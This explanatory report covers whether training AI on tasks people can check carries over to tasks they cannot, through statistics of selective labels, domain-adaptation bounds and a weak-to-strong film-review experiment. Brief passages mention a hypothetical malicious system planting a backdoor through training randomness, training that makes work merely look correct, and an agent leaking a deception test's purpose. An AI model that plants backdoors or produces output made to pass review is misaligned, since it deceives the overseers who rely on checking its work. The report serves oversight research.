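# How tasks people can check differ from tasks they cannot, and whether training on the first carries over to the second

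## What it means for a person to be able to check a task

Developers train AI systems such as chat assistants and coding agents largely on judgments of their work. The model produces a piece of work, a person or an automatic test marks it good or bad, and training makes work like the approved work more likely. When people make the judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call it very effective when the people giving feedback can tell good behaviour from bad. For a growing share of the work that models do, people cannot tell, or cannot tell in the time they have. It is an open question whether a model trained on work people can judge also does well on work they cannot. Answering it first requires a precise account of what it means to be able to tell.

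### Judge, time, tools and error

A task is checkable for a given judge if, with a given amount of time and given tools, that judge can tell right output from wrong at a stated error rate. It is uncheckable if no available judge can do this with the time and tools at hand. Whether a task is checkable therefore depends on the judge, the time, the tools and the error rate, as well as on the task.

A judge can have a low error rate without checking anything. If a model's work is right 95 times in 100, a judge who approves everything unread is wrong only 5% of the time. It is more useful to report two figures, the share of bad work the judge approves and the share of good work she rejects. For the judge who approves everything, these are 100% and 0%.

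Suppose a model writes a 200-line patch to stop a web shop from logging customers out during payment. The engineer who maintains the login code has an hour to check it and can run the shop's tests. With that time and access, the engineer catches 19 out of every 20 bad patches and rejects few good ones. The shop's owner accepts that error rate, so the task is checkable under these conditions.

A new colleague who has never seen the login code may catch only half of the bad patches. The maintainer would also fall below the mark if she had five minutes instead of an hour. Researchers also limit checking time on purpose. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024) described an experiment from his time at OpenAI in which judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right, because the problems were otherwise too easy for them.

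The checker's tools matter as much. In another of those experiments, the judges had to find faulty programs without running them or writing tests, and their verdicts were so noisy that the team could not establish whether a model that pointed out bugs had helped. Reviewers sometimes have good reason not to run code, for instance when it might contain a trojan. In his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

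Whether a person can check a task can change with the tolerated error rate or the size of the task, even if the person's skill stays the same. Letting through one bad patch in 20 is acceptable for a web shop but not for a pacemaker. If the request grows from one login page to every service the company runs, the patch may reach 20,000 lines, which the maintainer can't check in an hour.

How well a person can check an output also depends on who wrote it and why. The essay warns that work built to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. In its hypothetical example, a malicious system plants a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and an evaluator who does not know the trick would approve the code.

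*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses part of this relation in a formula, setting the cost of verifying a task equal to w × t / S, where w is the wage, t the time until feedback arrives and S the reviewer's stock of experience. People can afford to verify the task if that cost is below their budget. The formula omits the tolerated error, although in the patch example it matters as much as any of the other terms.

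Some tasks cannot be checked reliably, whatever the judge, time or tools. For example, a request might read "log customers out after the usual delay" when nobody ever wrote down the usual delay. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classes a task as unverifiable when the input the checker sees does not determine which outputs are acceptable, and proves that no fixed checking procedure can then be perfectly accurate. A task with many acceptable answers can still be verifiable, because a checker can accept them all.

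### Why the labels come from one side of the line

A label is the answer or verdict that a developer attaches to an input for training. A laboratory can collect verdicts even on uncheckable tasks, because a person who has to choose between two reports will choose one. But those verdicts record the judge's impression of the work, so the laboratory can vouch only for labels from checkable tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on verdicts about uncheckable tasks optimises work to look correct, so the remaining errors resemble the ones people miss.

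The rest of this report uses the following example. A laboratory asks a model for 1,000 pieces of work, including bug fixes, summaries, data analyses and plans for experiments. Its reviewers can check 600 of them with an error rate of 5%. They cannot check the other 400, so they leave those unlabelled. The laboratory then trains a more capable model on the 600 labels and wants to use it for all the kinds of work in the 1,000.

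The reviewers are the *weak supervisor*, the less capable source of labels, though experiments often use a small model instead. The model trained on their labels is the *strong student*. Each verdict is a *weak label*, which may be wrong. At a 5% error rate, about 30 of the 600 labels are wrong. The 600 labelled inputs form the *covered set*, and the remaining 400 form the *uncovered set*. If the student trains only on the 600 but does well on the 400, researchers call this *coverage expansion*.

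The last three terms follow *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), which illustrates them with a very crude supervisor. The supervisor labels a text positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. It gives no label to a review that calls a film dreary. A student that still classes the review as negative has expanded the coverage. A student that has only memorised the two words would score perfectly on the supervisor's labels without expanding the coverage.

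The covered set is not quite the same as the set of checkable tasks, because reviewers can be mistaken about what they can judge. Some of the 600 may belong with the 400.

### Leike's picture

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) plotted task difficulty against AI progress. Models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to begin failing around the point where the two lines cross.

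As the model improves, users bring it harder work, so with the same reviewers, hours and tools, the laboratory will be able to check fewer than 600 of the next 1,000 requests. The laboratory can counter this by hiring specialists or by giving reviewers an AI assistant that points to possible bugs, because confirming a reported bug is far easier than finding one.

How near the crossing is depends on the kind of work. Leike said in July 2024 that the people companies hired to judge chat answers could usually still tell good from bad. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a later remark of his that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman yet. Neither remark establishes how near the crossing is for a code base or a month-long project. The graph also places all tasks on a single scale, but people can be unable to check a task for reasons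 other than its difficulty.

### Five ways in which unchecked work differs

Length is the most obvious reason a task can be hard to check. To check the summary of a book, a person has to read the book. Even a reliable judge is more likely to make a mistake on longer work. Suppose she judges 99 pages out of 100 correctly and her errors are independent. The chance that she judges every page correctly is then about 90% for a 10-page report and about 5% for a 300-page one. OpenAI said it trained AI assistants to help reviewers because people struggle to spot every bug in a code base or every factual error in a long essay.

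Consequences may also take time to show. A bad patch to the login page brings complaints the same day, but a bad economic policy may take years to do visible harm, and by then its effects are mixed with those of other causes. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies work. Checking can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes training a model to make money, first with a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then a whole company, and notes that the risk rises as the feedback becomes more direct. Bowkis and colleagues see the extreme case in safety research, where testing an over-optimistic safety assessment may mean releasing a dangerous system.

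A person judging novel work has no precedents to compare it with. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Work by AI systems may also be unfamiliar because its mistakes need not resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and saves it under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few reviewers would look for this mistake, because human researchers would rarely make it.

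How easily people can check a claim depends on the field. Physicists can test most hypotheses quickly and find their errors, while in psychology, as the same paper points out, hypotheses are harder to verify and correction works less well. A related distinction is between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, and fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph shows a bus.

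Doing a task and checking it can differ in difficulty. Leike's optimism rests on the claim that checking is usually easier. His essay cites the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours in all to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that either committee is right.

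For some tasks, checking is no easier than doing. Anyone can write their own signature, but it is hard to tell whether a given signature is genuine. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), a study of AI models as checkers, found a group of tasks in which checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Recalling a fact is one example. Sudoku is different, because anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid.

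Some of these differences usually arrive together. Long projects tend to show their results late, and work at the edge of a field tends to be both novel and difficult. More capable models also produce more elaborate output, which ties length to difficulty. But they do come apart:

- A one-line forecast for the year 2040 is short, and nobody can check it for years.
- A formal proof may run to thousands of lines, and a proof-checking program can verify it in minutes.
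- A chess program may win with moves no grandmaster understands, and the result of the game is still plain to everyone.

The 600 checked pieces may therefore include long, novel and very difficult work, if there is a test for it. They will rarely include difficult work that has no test and whose faults take a long time to appear. If the student fails on such work, the laboratory will have trouble telling which of these differences caused the failure.

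### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift occurs when the cases people use a model on differ from the cases it trained on. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates three ways such a shift can lower a model's performance. In its example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job scored 70% there and 61% in Maryland.

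Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia. The laboratory can face the same problem. Suppose all 1,000 pieces of work are patches, and the student gets 95% right when a patch touches one file and 70% when it touches several. If 60 of the 600 checked patches touch several files, it scores 92.5% on the checked patches. If 200 of the 400 unchecked patches do, it scores 82.5% on those. The score falls only because the mix of patches has changed. Because the reviewers checked some patches of each kind, the laboratory can work out the lower score in advance, as long as the 60 checked multi-file patches are representative of the 200 unchecked ones.

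The unchecked tasks may also include kinds that hardly appear among the checked ones, which theorists call a failure of overlap. If 50 of the unchecked patches alter encryption code, which no reviewer is competent to judge, then the 600 labels include no similar case, and any estimate for those 50 is a guess.

The link between input and correct answer can also change. A person of the same age and schooling may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Among the patches, the request might be "make the nightly import faster". Leaving out a validation step is fine for the internal tools that the reviewers know, but a serious mistake for a payment system. If the request does not specify the system, the student receives identical words with opposite right answers.

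Cai and colleagues put the three into one equation. Let P stand for the training cases, Q for the cases in use and S for a blend that gives weight only to inputs which occur in both. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on input x under the training conditions and under the conditions of use, and let E_P, E_Q and E_S denote averages over the three sets of cases. The rise in error from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

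- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of meeting more of the hard but familiar inputs
- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of a changed link between input and answer
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in training

Computing the lower two terms requires R_Q, the error under the conditions of use, and estimating R_Q requires some correct answers from those conditions. Cai and colleagues assume that there are enough labelled people in Maryland to evaluate a model, if not to train one. The laboratory has no labels for its 400 patches, so it can compute only the top term, and only if it describes the patches coarsely, for example by the number of files they touch. If it describes them in full detail, no patch belongs to both sets, since the reviewers either labelled it or did not.

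## Theory: what checked tasks can prove about unchecked ones

The laboratory wants to know how much of the model's work is right across all 1,000 pieces, but its reviewers have judged only 600. Suppose they find 570 correct and, for now, that their verdicts are never wrong. The other 400 pieces could all be right or all be wrong, so between 570 and 970 pieces are correct, an overall accuracy of 57% to 97%.

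That range is 40 points wide because nobody checked 40% of the work. Collecting more work of the same kind does not narrow it. If reviewers checked 6,000 pieces out of 10,000 and found 95% of those 6,000 correct, the range would still run from 57% to 97%. To narrow it, the laboratory needs either verdicts on some of the unchecked work or an assumption about how the unchecked work relates to the checked work.

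Lenders have the same problem, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on very small loans. Its records showed repayment only for loans that its officers had approved. The company could therefore check who was right when the model would have rejected a borrower whom the officers accepted, but not when the model would have accepted an applicant whom they rejected. The gap between the best and worst case for the model is proportional to the number of applicants whom only the model would have accepted.

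D'Amour also explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the gap by combining two groups of decision-makers. Suppose the laboratory sends each piece of work at random to one of two teams. Out of every 1,000 pieces each receives, the first team finds 570 right and 30 wrong, and the second finds 400 right and 100 wrong. Both leave the rest undecided. Because the split is random, at least 570 pieces in every 1,000 must be right and at least 100 must be wrong, so accuracy lies between 57% and 90%. The laboratory cannot add the two teams' counts, because both teams may be able to judge the same pieces.

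### Support overlap and importance weighting

Suppose the laboratory records some facts about each piece of work, such as how many files a patch touches. Call this description x, and let e(x) be the chance that reviewers check a piece with description x. Support overlap holds if e(x) is above zero for every x that occurs in use.

Researchers who use records to compare treated and untreated people need a stricter version. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 0 < e(x) < 1, where e(x) is a person's chance of receiving the treatment. These researchers need people of every kind in both groups, while the laboratory needs only checked work of every kind, so the lower limit is enough for it.

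With overlap, the laboratory can use importance weighting, which means counting some checked pieces more heavily than others so that together they resemble the whole. Let q(x) be the share of all work that has description x, p(x) its share of the checked work, and R(x) the model's error rate on it. Summing over all descriptions, the overall error is

Σ q(x) · R(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · R(x)

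The left side is the figure the laboratory wants. The right side is an average over checked work alone, with each piece weighted by q(x) / p(x).

In the earlier example, 60 of the 600 checked patches and 200 of the 400 unchecked ones touch several files. Multi-file patches make up 26% of all patches but only 10% of the checked ones, so each checked multi-file patch has a weight of 2.6. Single-file patches make up 74% of all patches and 90% of the checked ones, so each checked one has a weight of 0.82. With 70% of multi-file and 95% of single-file patches correct, the weighted accuracy is 88.5%, compared with 92.5% unweighted.

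Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, describe reweighting as a well-known solution if the sample and population differ only in variables the researcher observes, which here means the number of files. They add that in many cases the two also differ in ways the researcher does not observe.

Even when overlap holds, it can be too weak to give a precise estimate. If reviewers check one in 100 patches of some kind, each checked patch stands for 100, and one unusual patch can change the estimate a lot. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues give a formula for the lowest variance such methods can reach. It has e(x) in the denominator, so the variance grows as e(x) shrinks. Researchers therefore usually assume *strict overlap*, meaning that e(x) never falls below some fixed value above zero.

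### Fixed limits and random audits

Importance weighting fails if the input alone determines whether anyone can check it. In the film-review example of Lang and colleagues, a review that contains neither of the supervisor's two words has e(x) = 0. Its share of the labelled data, p(x), is also zero, so its weight requires dividing by zero. They conclude that importance weighting cannot work in this setting. The laboratory has the same problem with patches to encryption code if no reviewer can ever judge them.

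The laboratory could make checked and unchecked patches appear to overlap by describing them more coarsely. If it records only the number of files each patch changes, an encryption patch looks like any other patch of that size. But the laboratory then has to assume that whatever stops reviewers from judging encryption code doesn't affect how often the model gets that code wrong.

The laboratory can estimate overall accuracy if every piece of work has some small chance of a much more expensive check. Suppose it picks 20 of the 400 unchecked pieces at random and pays outside specialists to spend two weeks on each. Every unchecked piece has the same chance of being picked, which guarantees overlap and lets each audited piece stand for 20. If the specialists find 14 of the 20 correct, the laboratory can estimate that 280 of the 400 are, which makes overall accuracy 85%. With only 20 audits, the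 sampling error is about eight points either way, so the range is roughly 77% to 93%. Eighty audits would halve the error.

Some work, such as a forecast for 2040, cannot be audited no matter how much is spent. Other audits may cost more than the specialists' fees. For example, a lender can find out whether a doubtful applicant would repay only by making the loan. IBM Research (2021) treated such decisions as a trade-off between costs now and better decisions later. In its formula, a successful acceptance earns 1 − c, a failed one loses c, and a rejection earns nothing.

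### When the verdict depends on the answer

Even with overlap, accuracy among judged outputs overstates accuracy among all outputs if reviewers reach a verdict more often on right work than on wrong work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are right, and reviewers reach a verdict on 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones, perhaps because subtle faults leave them unsure. They judge 720 right outputs and 60 wrong ones, so accuracy among the judged outputs is 720 out of 780, or 92%, while accuracy among all outputs is 80%. Overlap holds in this example because every output had at least a 30% chance of a verdict.

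The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two verdict rates. Reviewers are three times as likely to reach a verdict on a right output as on a wrong one, so the odds that an output is right rise from 4 to 1 in the full set to 12 to 1 in the judged set. Weighting cannot correct this if right and wrong outputs have the same description, because both then receive the same weight. The worst-case range remains valid. With 720 of 1,000 outputs known to be right and 60 known to be wrong, accuracy lies between 72% and 94%.

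Measured accuracy can also be too low, because wrong outputs can be easier to judge than right ones. For example, one failing test proves a patch wrong, but passing tests cannot prove it right, however many there are. If reviewers reached a verdict on 40% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, they would judge 320 right and 160 wrong, and accuracy would appear to be 67% instead of 80%. The laboratory cannot tell whether its figure is too high or too low unless it knows how the quality of an output is related to whether reviewers reach a verdict on it.

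### Selective labels in the courts

Researchers call labels selective when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies bail as one example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. Judges may also react to things not in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court, so released and detained defendants can differ even if their files match.

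Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because their outcomes are on record. They let the algorithm detain the ones it rates riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compare its results with that judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. It also gives no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain, just as the laboratory's most versatile reviewer gives none about patches that even she cannot judge.

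De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if the records contain everything the judges relied on. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for such defendants to reweight. They propose filling in missing labels in cases where experts decide consistently. This assumes that consistent decisions reflect the experts' view of the outcome, as when judges always detain defendants they consider risky. The remedy is of little use to the laboratory, because reviewers who always skip encryption patches are not judging whether the patches work.

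### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when evaluating diagnostic tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, uses the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as its example. A biopsy determines whether a man has the disease, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. The resulting error in the test's measured accuracy is called verification bias.

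Begg and Greenes proposed a widely used correction in 1983. Suppose 1,000 men take a test, and 100 test positive and 900 negative. Doctors biopsy 80 of the positive men and find 40 cancers, and biopsy 90 of the negative men and find 9. Among the men with biopsies, the test caught 40 of 49 cancers, or 82%. Half of the biopsied positive men and a tenth of the biopsied negative men had cancer, so the correction estimates 50 cancers among all 100 positive men and 90 among all 900 negative men. By that estimate, the test caught 50 of 140 cancers, or 36%.

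The correction assumes that among patients with the same test result and other recorded information, doctors' choice of whom to biopsy does not depend on who has the disease. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on breast cancer diagnosis, includes imaging and clinical findings in that information. If doctors chose the 90 negative men because of unrecorded symptoms, the rate of one in ten is too high for the negative men they did not biopsy.

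The corrected figure also depends heavily on the nine cancers found among the negative men. If the biopsies had found six, the estimate would be 45%. The simulation study concludes that the corrections are inadequate when the test missed few people with the disease (false negatives). If doctors had biopsied none of the negative men, overlap would have failed and there would be no rate to apply to them. To use the method, the laboratory's reviewers would have to examine some of the work they normally skip, chosen for reasons unrelated to its quality.

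### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theorists ask how badly a model that trained in one domain can do in another, for instance a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now sorts a new user's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give an upper limit. Write S for the checked work and T for the unchecked work. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit for any model h is

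error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- The error on S comes from the labels the laboratory already has.
- The distance d(S, T) measures how differently the two sets of inputs look to the class of models under consideration. Take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. d is twice the largest such difference that any pair produces, and estimating it requires no labels.
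- λ is the lowest total of error on S and error on T that any single model in the class achieves.

The laboratory cannot estimate λ, because λ includes an error rate on unchecked work. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both kinds of work, so the laboratory cannot expect training on S to produce a model that does well on T. Requests like "make the nightly import faster" can make λ large, because the right answer depends on an unspecified system.

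To prove the limit, let h* be the model with the lowest total error. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher on T than on S. On S, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these three bounds gives the limit.

The d term is also a problem for large models. No input is in both S and T, so a flexible enough class of models contains two that agree on every checked input and disagree on every unchecked one. Then ½ d equals 1, so the limit on the error is at least 100% and rules out nothing.

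With labels from a few audits, the laboratory can do better by training on a blend that gives weight α to error on the audited work and 1 − α to error on the checked work. The blended error differs from the true error on T by at most (1 − α) × (½ d + λ). A larger α lowers this limit but makes the result depend more on a handful of audits. In the paper's experiments on judging whether texts are positive or negative, well-chosen values of α beat using only one source of labels or weighting both equally.

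### Impossibility results

The laboratory cannot measure λ, and it cannot avoid the problem by assuming that the link between input and right answer is the same for checked and unchecked work. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption, called covariate shift, cannot replace a small λ or a small d.

One of their constructions puts the inputs at equal distances along a line. The checked inputs are the odd-numbered points, and the right answer for all of them is 0. The unchecked inputs are the even-numbered points, and their right answer is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in another. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no point is in both sets. For simple models that cut the line in one place, d is close to zero. A learner receives the same data in both versions and has to treat them alike, so its error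 rates on the unchecked inputs in the two versions add up to 100%. In at least one version it is wrong half the time or more, however much data it has.

These examples have no overlap, but according to the paper, giving every missing point a very small weight would not change the outcome. Overlap would then hold formally, but with a small enough weight, the labels are unlikely to include any even-numbered point.

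Reweighting can also do harm. In another example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a model can choose only a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The checked inputs are spread evenly, and their right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. All the inputs in use lie above 0.9. Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, which gets 10% of the checked inputs wrong. Reweighting counts only the checked inputs above 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1. If the right answer above 0.9 is still 1 in use, reweighting gets every input in use right and the ordinary method gets every one wrong. If the right answer there is 0 in use, the results are reversed. The checked labels and the unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so the laboratory cannot use them to decide whether to reweight.

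Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed to adapt to a new domain grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find that in some settings most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from the new domain, with only the usual number of labels. A laboratory has plenty of unlabelled requests, so the second result is useful where its assumptions hold.

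### More detail, less overlap

The laboratory could record more about each piece of work, so that checked and unchecked pieces with the same description really are alike. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues show that this makes overlap harder to satisfy, because records with more variables better predict whether a piece was checked. If every piece has at least a 10% chance of being in either group, no classifier can tell checked pieces from unchecked ones with more than 90% accuracy, whatever the records contain.

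Suppose a model is given the full text of the 1,000 requests, predicts which ones the reviewers checked, and is wrong about only 10. The group it predicts to be unchecked then contains at least 390 requests, of which at most 10 were checked. Each of those 10 would have to represent about 39 requests, and reviewers may have been able to check them because they were unusual.

Researchers often respond to poor overlap by *trimming*, which means dropping the cases that have no counterparts in the other group. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues point out that this generally changes the quantity under study. If the laboratory trimmed, it would drop most of the 400 pieces it set out to learn about.

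### What a useful prior adds

Overlap becomes less important if the laboratory can assume something about the outcomes. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues note that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, researchers can measure it where overlap holds and extend the result to everyone else. Likewise, if the student's success on a patch depended only on the patch's length and programming language, reviewers would only need to have checked patches of each length and language, even if nobody had ever judged an encryption patch.

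The impossibility theorems don't rule this out. They apply to learners that must succeed whatever the right answers to the unchecked inputs are. Real answers follow regularities, and a student may have learned many of them before it receives any of the 600 labels.

In the film-review example, a student that only counts words may memorise the supervisor's two words and learn nothing else. Lang and colleagues report that a student built on SentenceBERT, an existing model that represents the meaning of sentences, does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word, even though it has the same labels and the same lack of overlap.

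Theory that ignores the student's prior cannot separate the two. Lang and colleagues examine an earlier upper limit on the error from this kind of training. With two equally common answers, 60% of inputs labelled and 5% of those labels wrong, the limit is about 51%. Forty of those points come from counting every unlabelled input as a mistake, although random guessing would get half of them right.

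A prior is an assumption about the unchecked work, and the 600 labels may not test it. Two students can agree on all 600 labelled pieces and differ on most of the 400 unchecked ones. To tell them apart, the laboratory needs audits or a reason to expect that a student that fails on unlabelled inputs will also fail on similar labelled ones. The expansion condition would provide such a reason.

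## Theory: how labels can spread to inputs that have none

A student that mistakes one broken patch for a working one will probably make the same mistake on similar patches. If reviewers labelled some of those patches, the student's answers will disagree with their labels, and the laboratory can count the disagreements. Lang and colleagues use this idea to prove a theorem that limits the student's error on inputs without labels, provided that groups of these inputs have enough labelled neighbours. This requirement is called the expansion condition.

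The theorem is about classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list. The laboratory can apply it by training the student to sort patches into working and broken ones. The theorem treats each right answer separately, so consider only patches that really are broken. Suppose the reviewers checked 200 of them, marked 180 as broken and passed the other 20. The reviewers could not check another 100 broken patches.

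### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

Someone first has to decide which inputs count as neighbours. The neighbours of a text might be its fluent paraphrases, or texts within a certain distance of it in the student's internal representation. Two patches might be neighbours if they make the same change in different parts of the code, such as login code that the reviewers know and billing code that they don't. The theorem allows any choice, as long as being neighbours is mutual.

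A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the same answer, right or wrong, to that input and to all its neighbours.

*Expansion* compares the size of a group with the size of its neighbourhood. Let A and B be two sets of inputs, U any group within B, and N(U) all the neighbours of that group. Then (c, q)-expansion holds on (A, B) if, for every U that makes up more than a share q of B,

share of A that lies in N(U) > c × share of B that lies in U

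If B is the 100 unchecked broken patches, A is the 180 correctly labelled ones, c = 0.8 and q = 0.05, then any 10 patches in B must together have neighbours making up more than 8% of A, which is at least 15 patches. Groups of five or fewer need not have any neighbours in A.

Only groups of inputs the student could produce have to expand. Any group it could robustly get wrong must expand to the correctly labelled inputs, and any it could robustly get right must expand to the wrongly labelled ones.

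### The theorem in numbers

Suppose the trained student disagrees with the reviewers on 24 of the 200 checked broken patches, or 12%. The student is not robust at five of the 100 unchecked broken patches. Of the other 95, it wrongly passes some number u and catches the remaining 95 − u.

- The u mistakes have neighbours among more than 0.8u% of the 180 correctly labelled patches, which is 1.44u patches. Because the student is robust, it passes those neighbours too. The reviewers marked them as broken, so the student disagrees with every one of these labels.
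- The 95 − u right answers have neighbours among more than 0.8(95 − u)% of the 20 wrongly labelled patches, which is 0.16(95 − u) patches. The student marks those neighbours as broken. The reviewers passed them, so the student disagrees with these labels as well.

The two kinds of disagreement add up to at most 24, so 1.44u + 0.16(95 − u) ≤ 24, which means u is at most 6.9. Even if the student gets all five non-robust patches wrong, it makes at most 11.9 mistakes on the 100 unchecked patches, or about 12%.

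In general, let α be the error rate of the weak labels, δ the student's rate of disagreement with them, and ρ the share of uncovered inputs at which the student is not robust. The theorem states that

error on uncovered inputs ≤ (1 + α / (1 − 2α)) · ρ + max(q, (δ − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

The theorem applies only if δ + ρ < c(1 − q − α). This condition excludes students that get nearly every uncovered input wrong. With α = 0.10, δ = 0.12, ρ = 0.05 and q = 0.05, c must be above 0.2. The limit on the error is 12% at c = 0.8 and 23% at c = 0.5. At c = 0.25 it is 53%, which is higher than the error from guessing between two answers. These quantities describe all inputs that could occur, and the laboratory's patches are only a sample of those.

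The second bullet point requires unchecked patches to have neighbours that the reviewers got wrong. This condition accounts for some of the 24 disagreements. Without it, the laboratory has to allow that all 24 might come from the student's own mistakes, and the limit at c = 0.8 rises from 12% to 22%.

By the same arithmetic, a robust student cannot copy all 200 of its teacher's labels if the other assumptions hold. At c = 0.8, its right answers on unchecked patches mean it must disagree with at least 14 of the 20 wrong labels. A companion theorem for checked patches uses expansion from correctly to wrongly labelled inputs. With the same figures, it limits the student's error on those patches to about 8%, below the 10% error of its labels, which guarantees some pseudolabel correction. This guarantee may fail if reviewers always miss one type of bug, because the patches they mislabel may then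 have no correctly labelled neighbours.

Few students give the same answer on every neighbour of an input. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which a student counts as robust at an input if it changes its answer on, say, at most 20% of the neighbours. If the student changes its answer on 1% of neighbours on average, at most 5% of inputs can fail to meet this standard. This version requires a stricter expansion condition, in which a group's neighbourhood must stay large even without the 20% of its links whose loss would shrink it most.

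### Where the condition holds by design

An older result on *co-training* is a special case of the theorem. Blum and Mitchell studied this method in 1998 for inputs that have two separate descriptions, such as a web page's own words and the links that point to it. Suppose a weak rule labels pages by topic using only the links, while the student uses only the words. If links and words are independent among pages on the same topic, then c = 1 and q = 0, and the student is always robust because neighbours have identical words. With a label error of 10% and a disagreement rate of 12%, the student's error on unlabelled pages is at most 2.5%.

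The limit is so low because, to the student, the labelled pages on a topic look like a random sample of all pages on that topic. For the laboratory, whatever stops reviewers from judging a patch would have to not show up in anything the student uses. That seems unlikely for encryption code, which looks different from login code.

Expansion is a weaker condition than independence, since c can be below 1 and small groups are exempt. Lang and colleagues also relate it, loosely, to the distance d in the limit by Ben-David and colleagues. If the class of models is very flexible, d makes that limit too large to be useful. If every model in the class is robust and the inputs expand, a model cannot make many mistakes on unchecked inputs without making some on checked ones, so d should be small.

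### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested their assumptions on IMDb film reviews, labelling a review positive if it contained the word "incredible" and negative if it contained "horrible". This rule covers only 6% of the reviews, and many of its labels are wrong. For example, a review that calls watching a film an incredible burden gets a positive label.

The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT. The researchers trained it five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled reviews. To create neighbours, a language model paraphrased each labelled review without the two words, which turned it into an uncovered input. The researchers estimated c by dividing the share of these paraphrases that the student got wrong by the share of real uncovered reviews that it got wrong. They estimated c for wrongly labelled reviews in a similar way, using the student's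 right answers.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among covered reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels, worst run | 12% | 29% |
| c, to correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| c, to wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Limit on error, uncovered reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Actual error on uncovered reviews, worst run | 16% | 29% |

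Both actual errors are below their limits and well below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over the five runs, the student was right on 86% of the uncovered negative reviews and 75% of the uncovered positive ones. It was right on only 69% of the covered positive reviews, so unlabelled inputs are not always harder.

The 37% limit for negative reviews is fragile. The student's mistakes were much rarer among paraphrases of labelled reviews than among real uncovered ones, so c is only 0.16. At that value, the theorem applies only if δ plus ρ, the share of non-robust reviews, is below about 0.14. δ alone is 0.12, and the calculation leaves out ρ. By the inequality in the proof, each percentage point of non-robust reviews would add about four points to the limit, and above roughly two points the theorem would stop applying.

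A student that only counts words learned nothing beyond the rule. It matched the rule's accuracy on covered reviews and labeled every uncovered review negative. The same type of student reaches 85% accuracy when trained on true labels, so it could have represented a much better classifier. It lacks robustness in the theorem's sense, because its prediction changes when a paraphrase drops the word "incredible".

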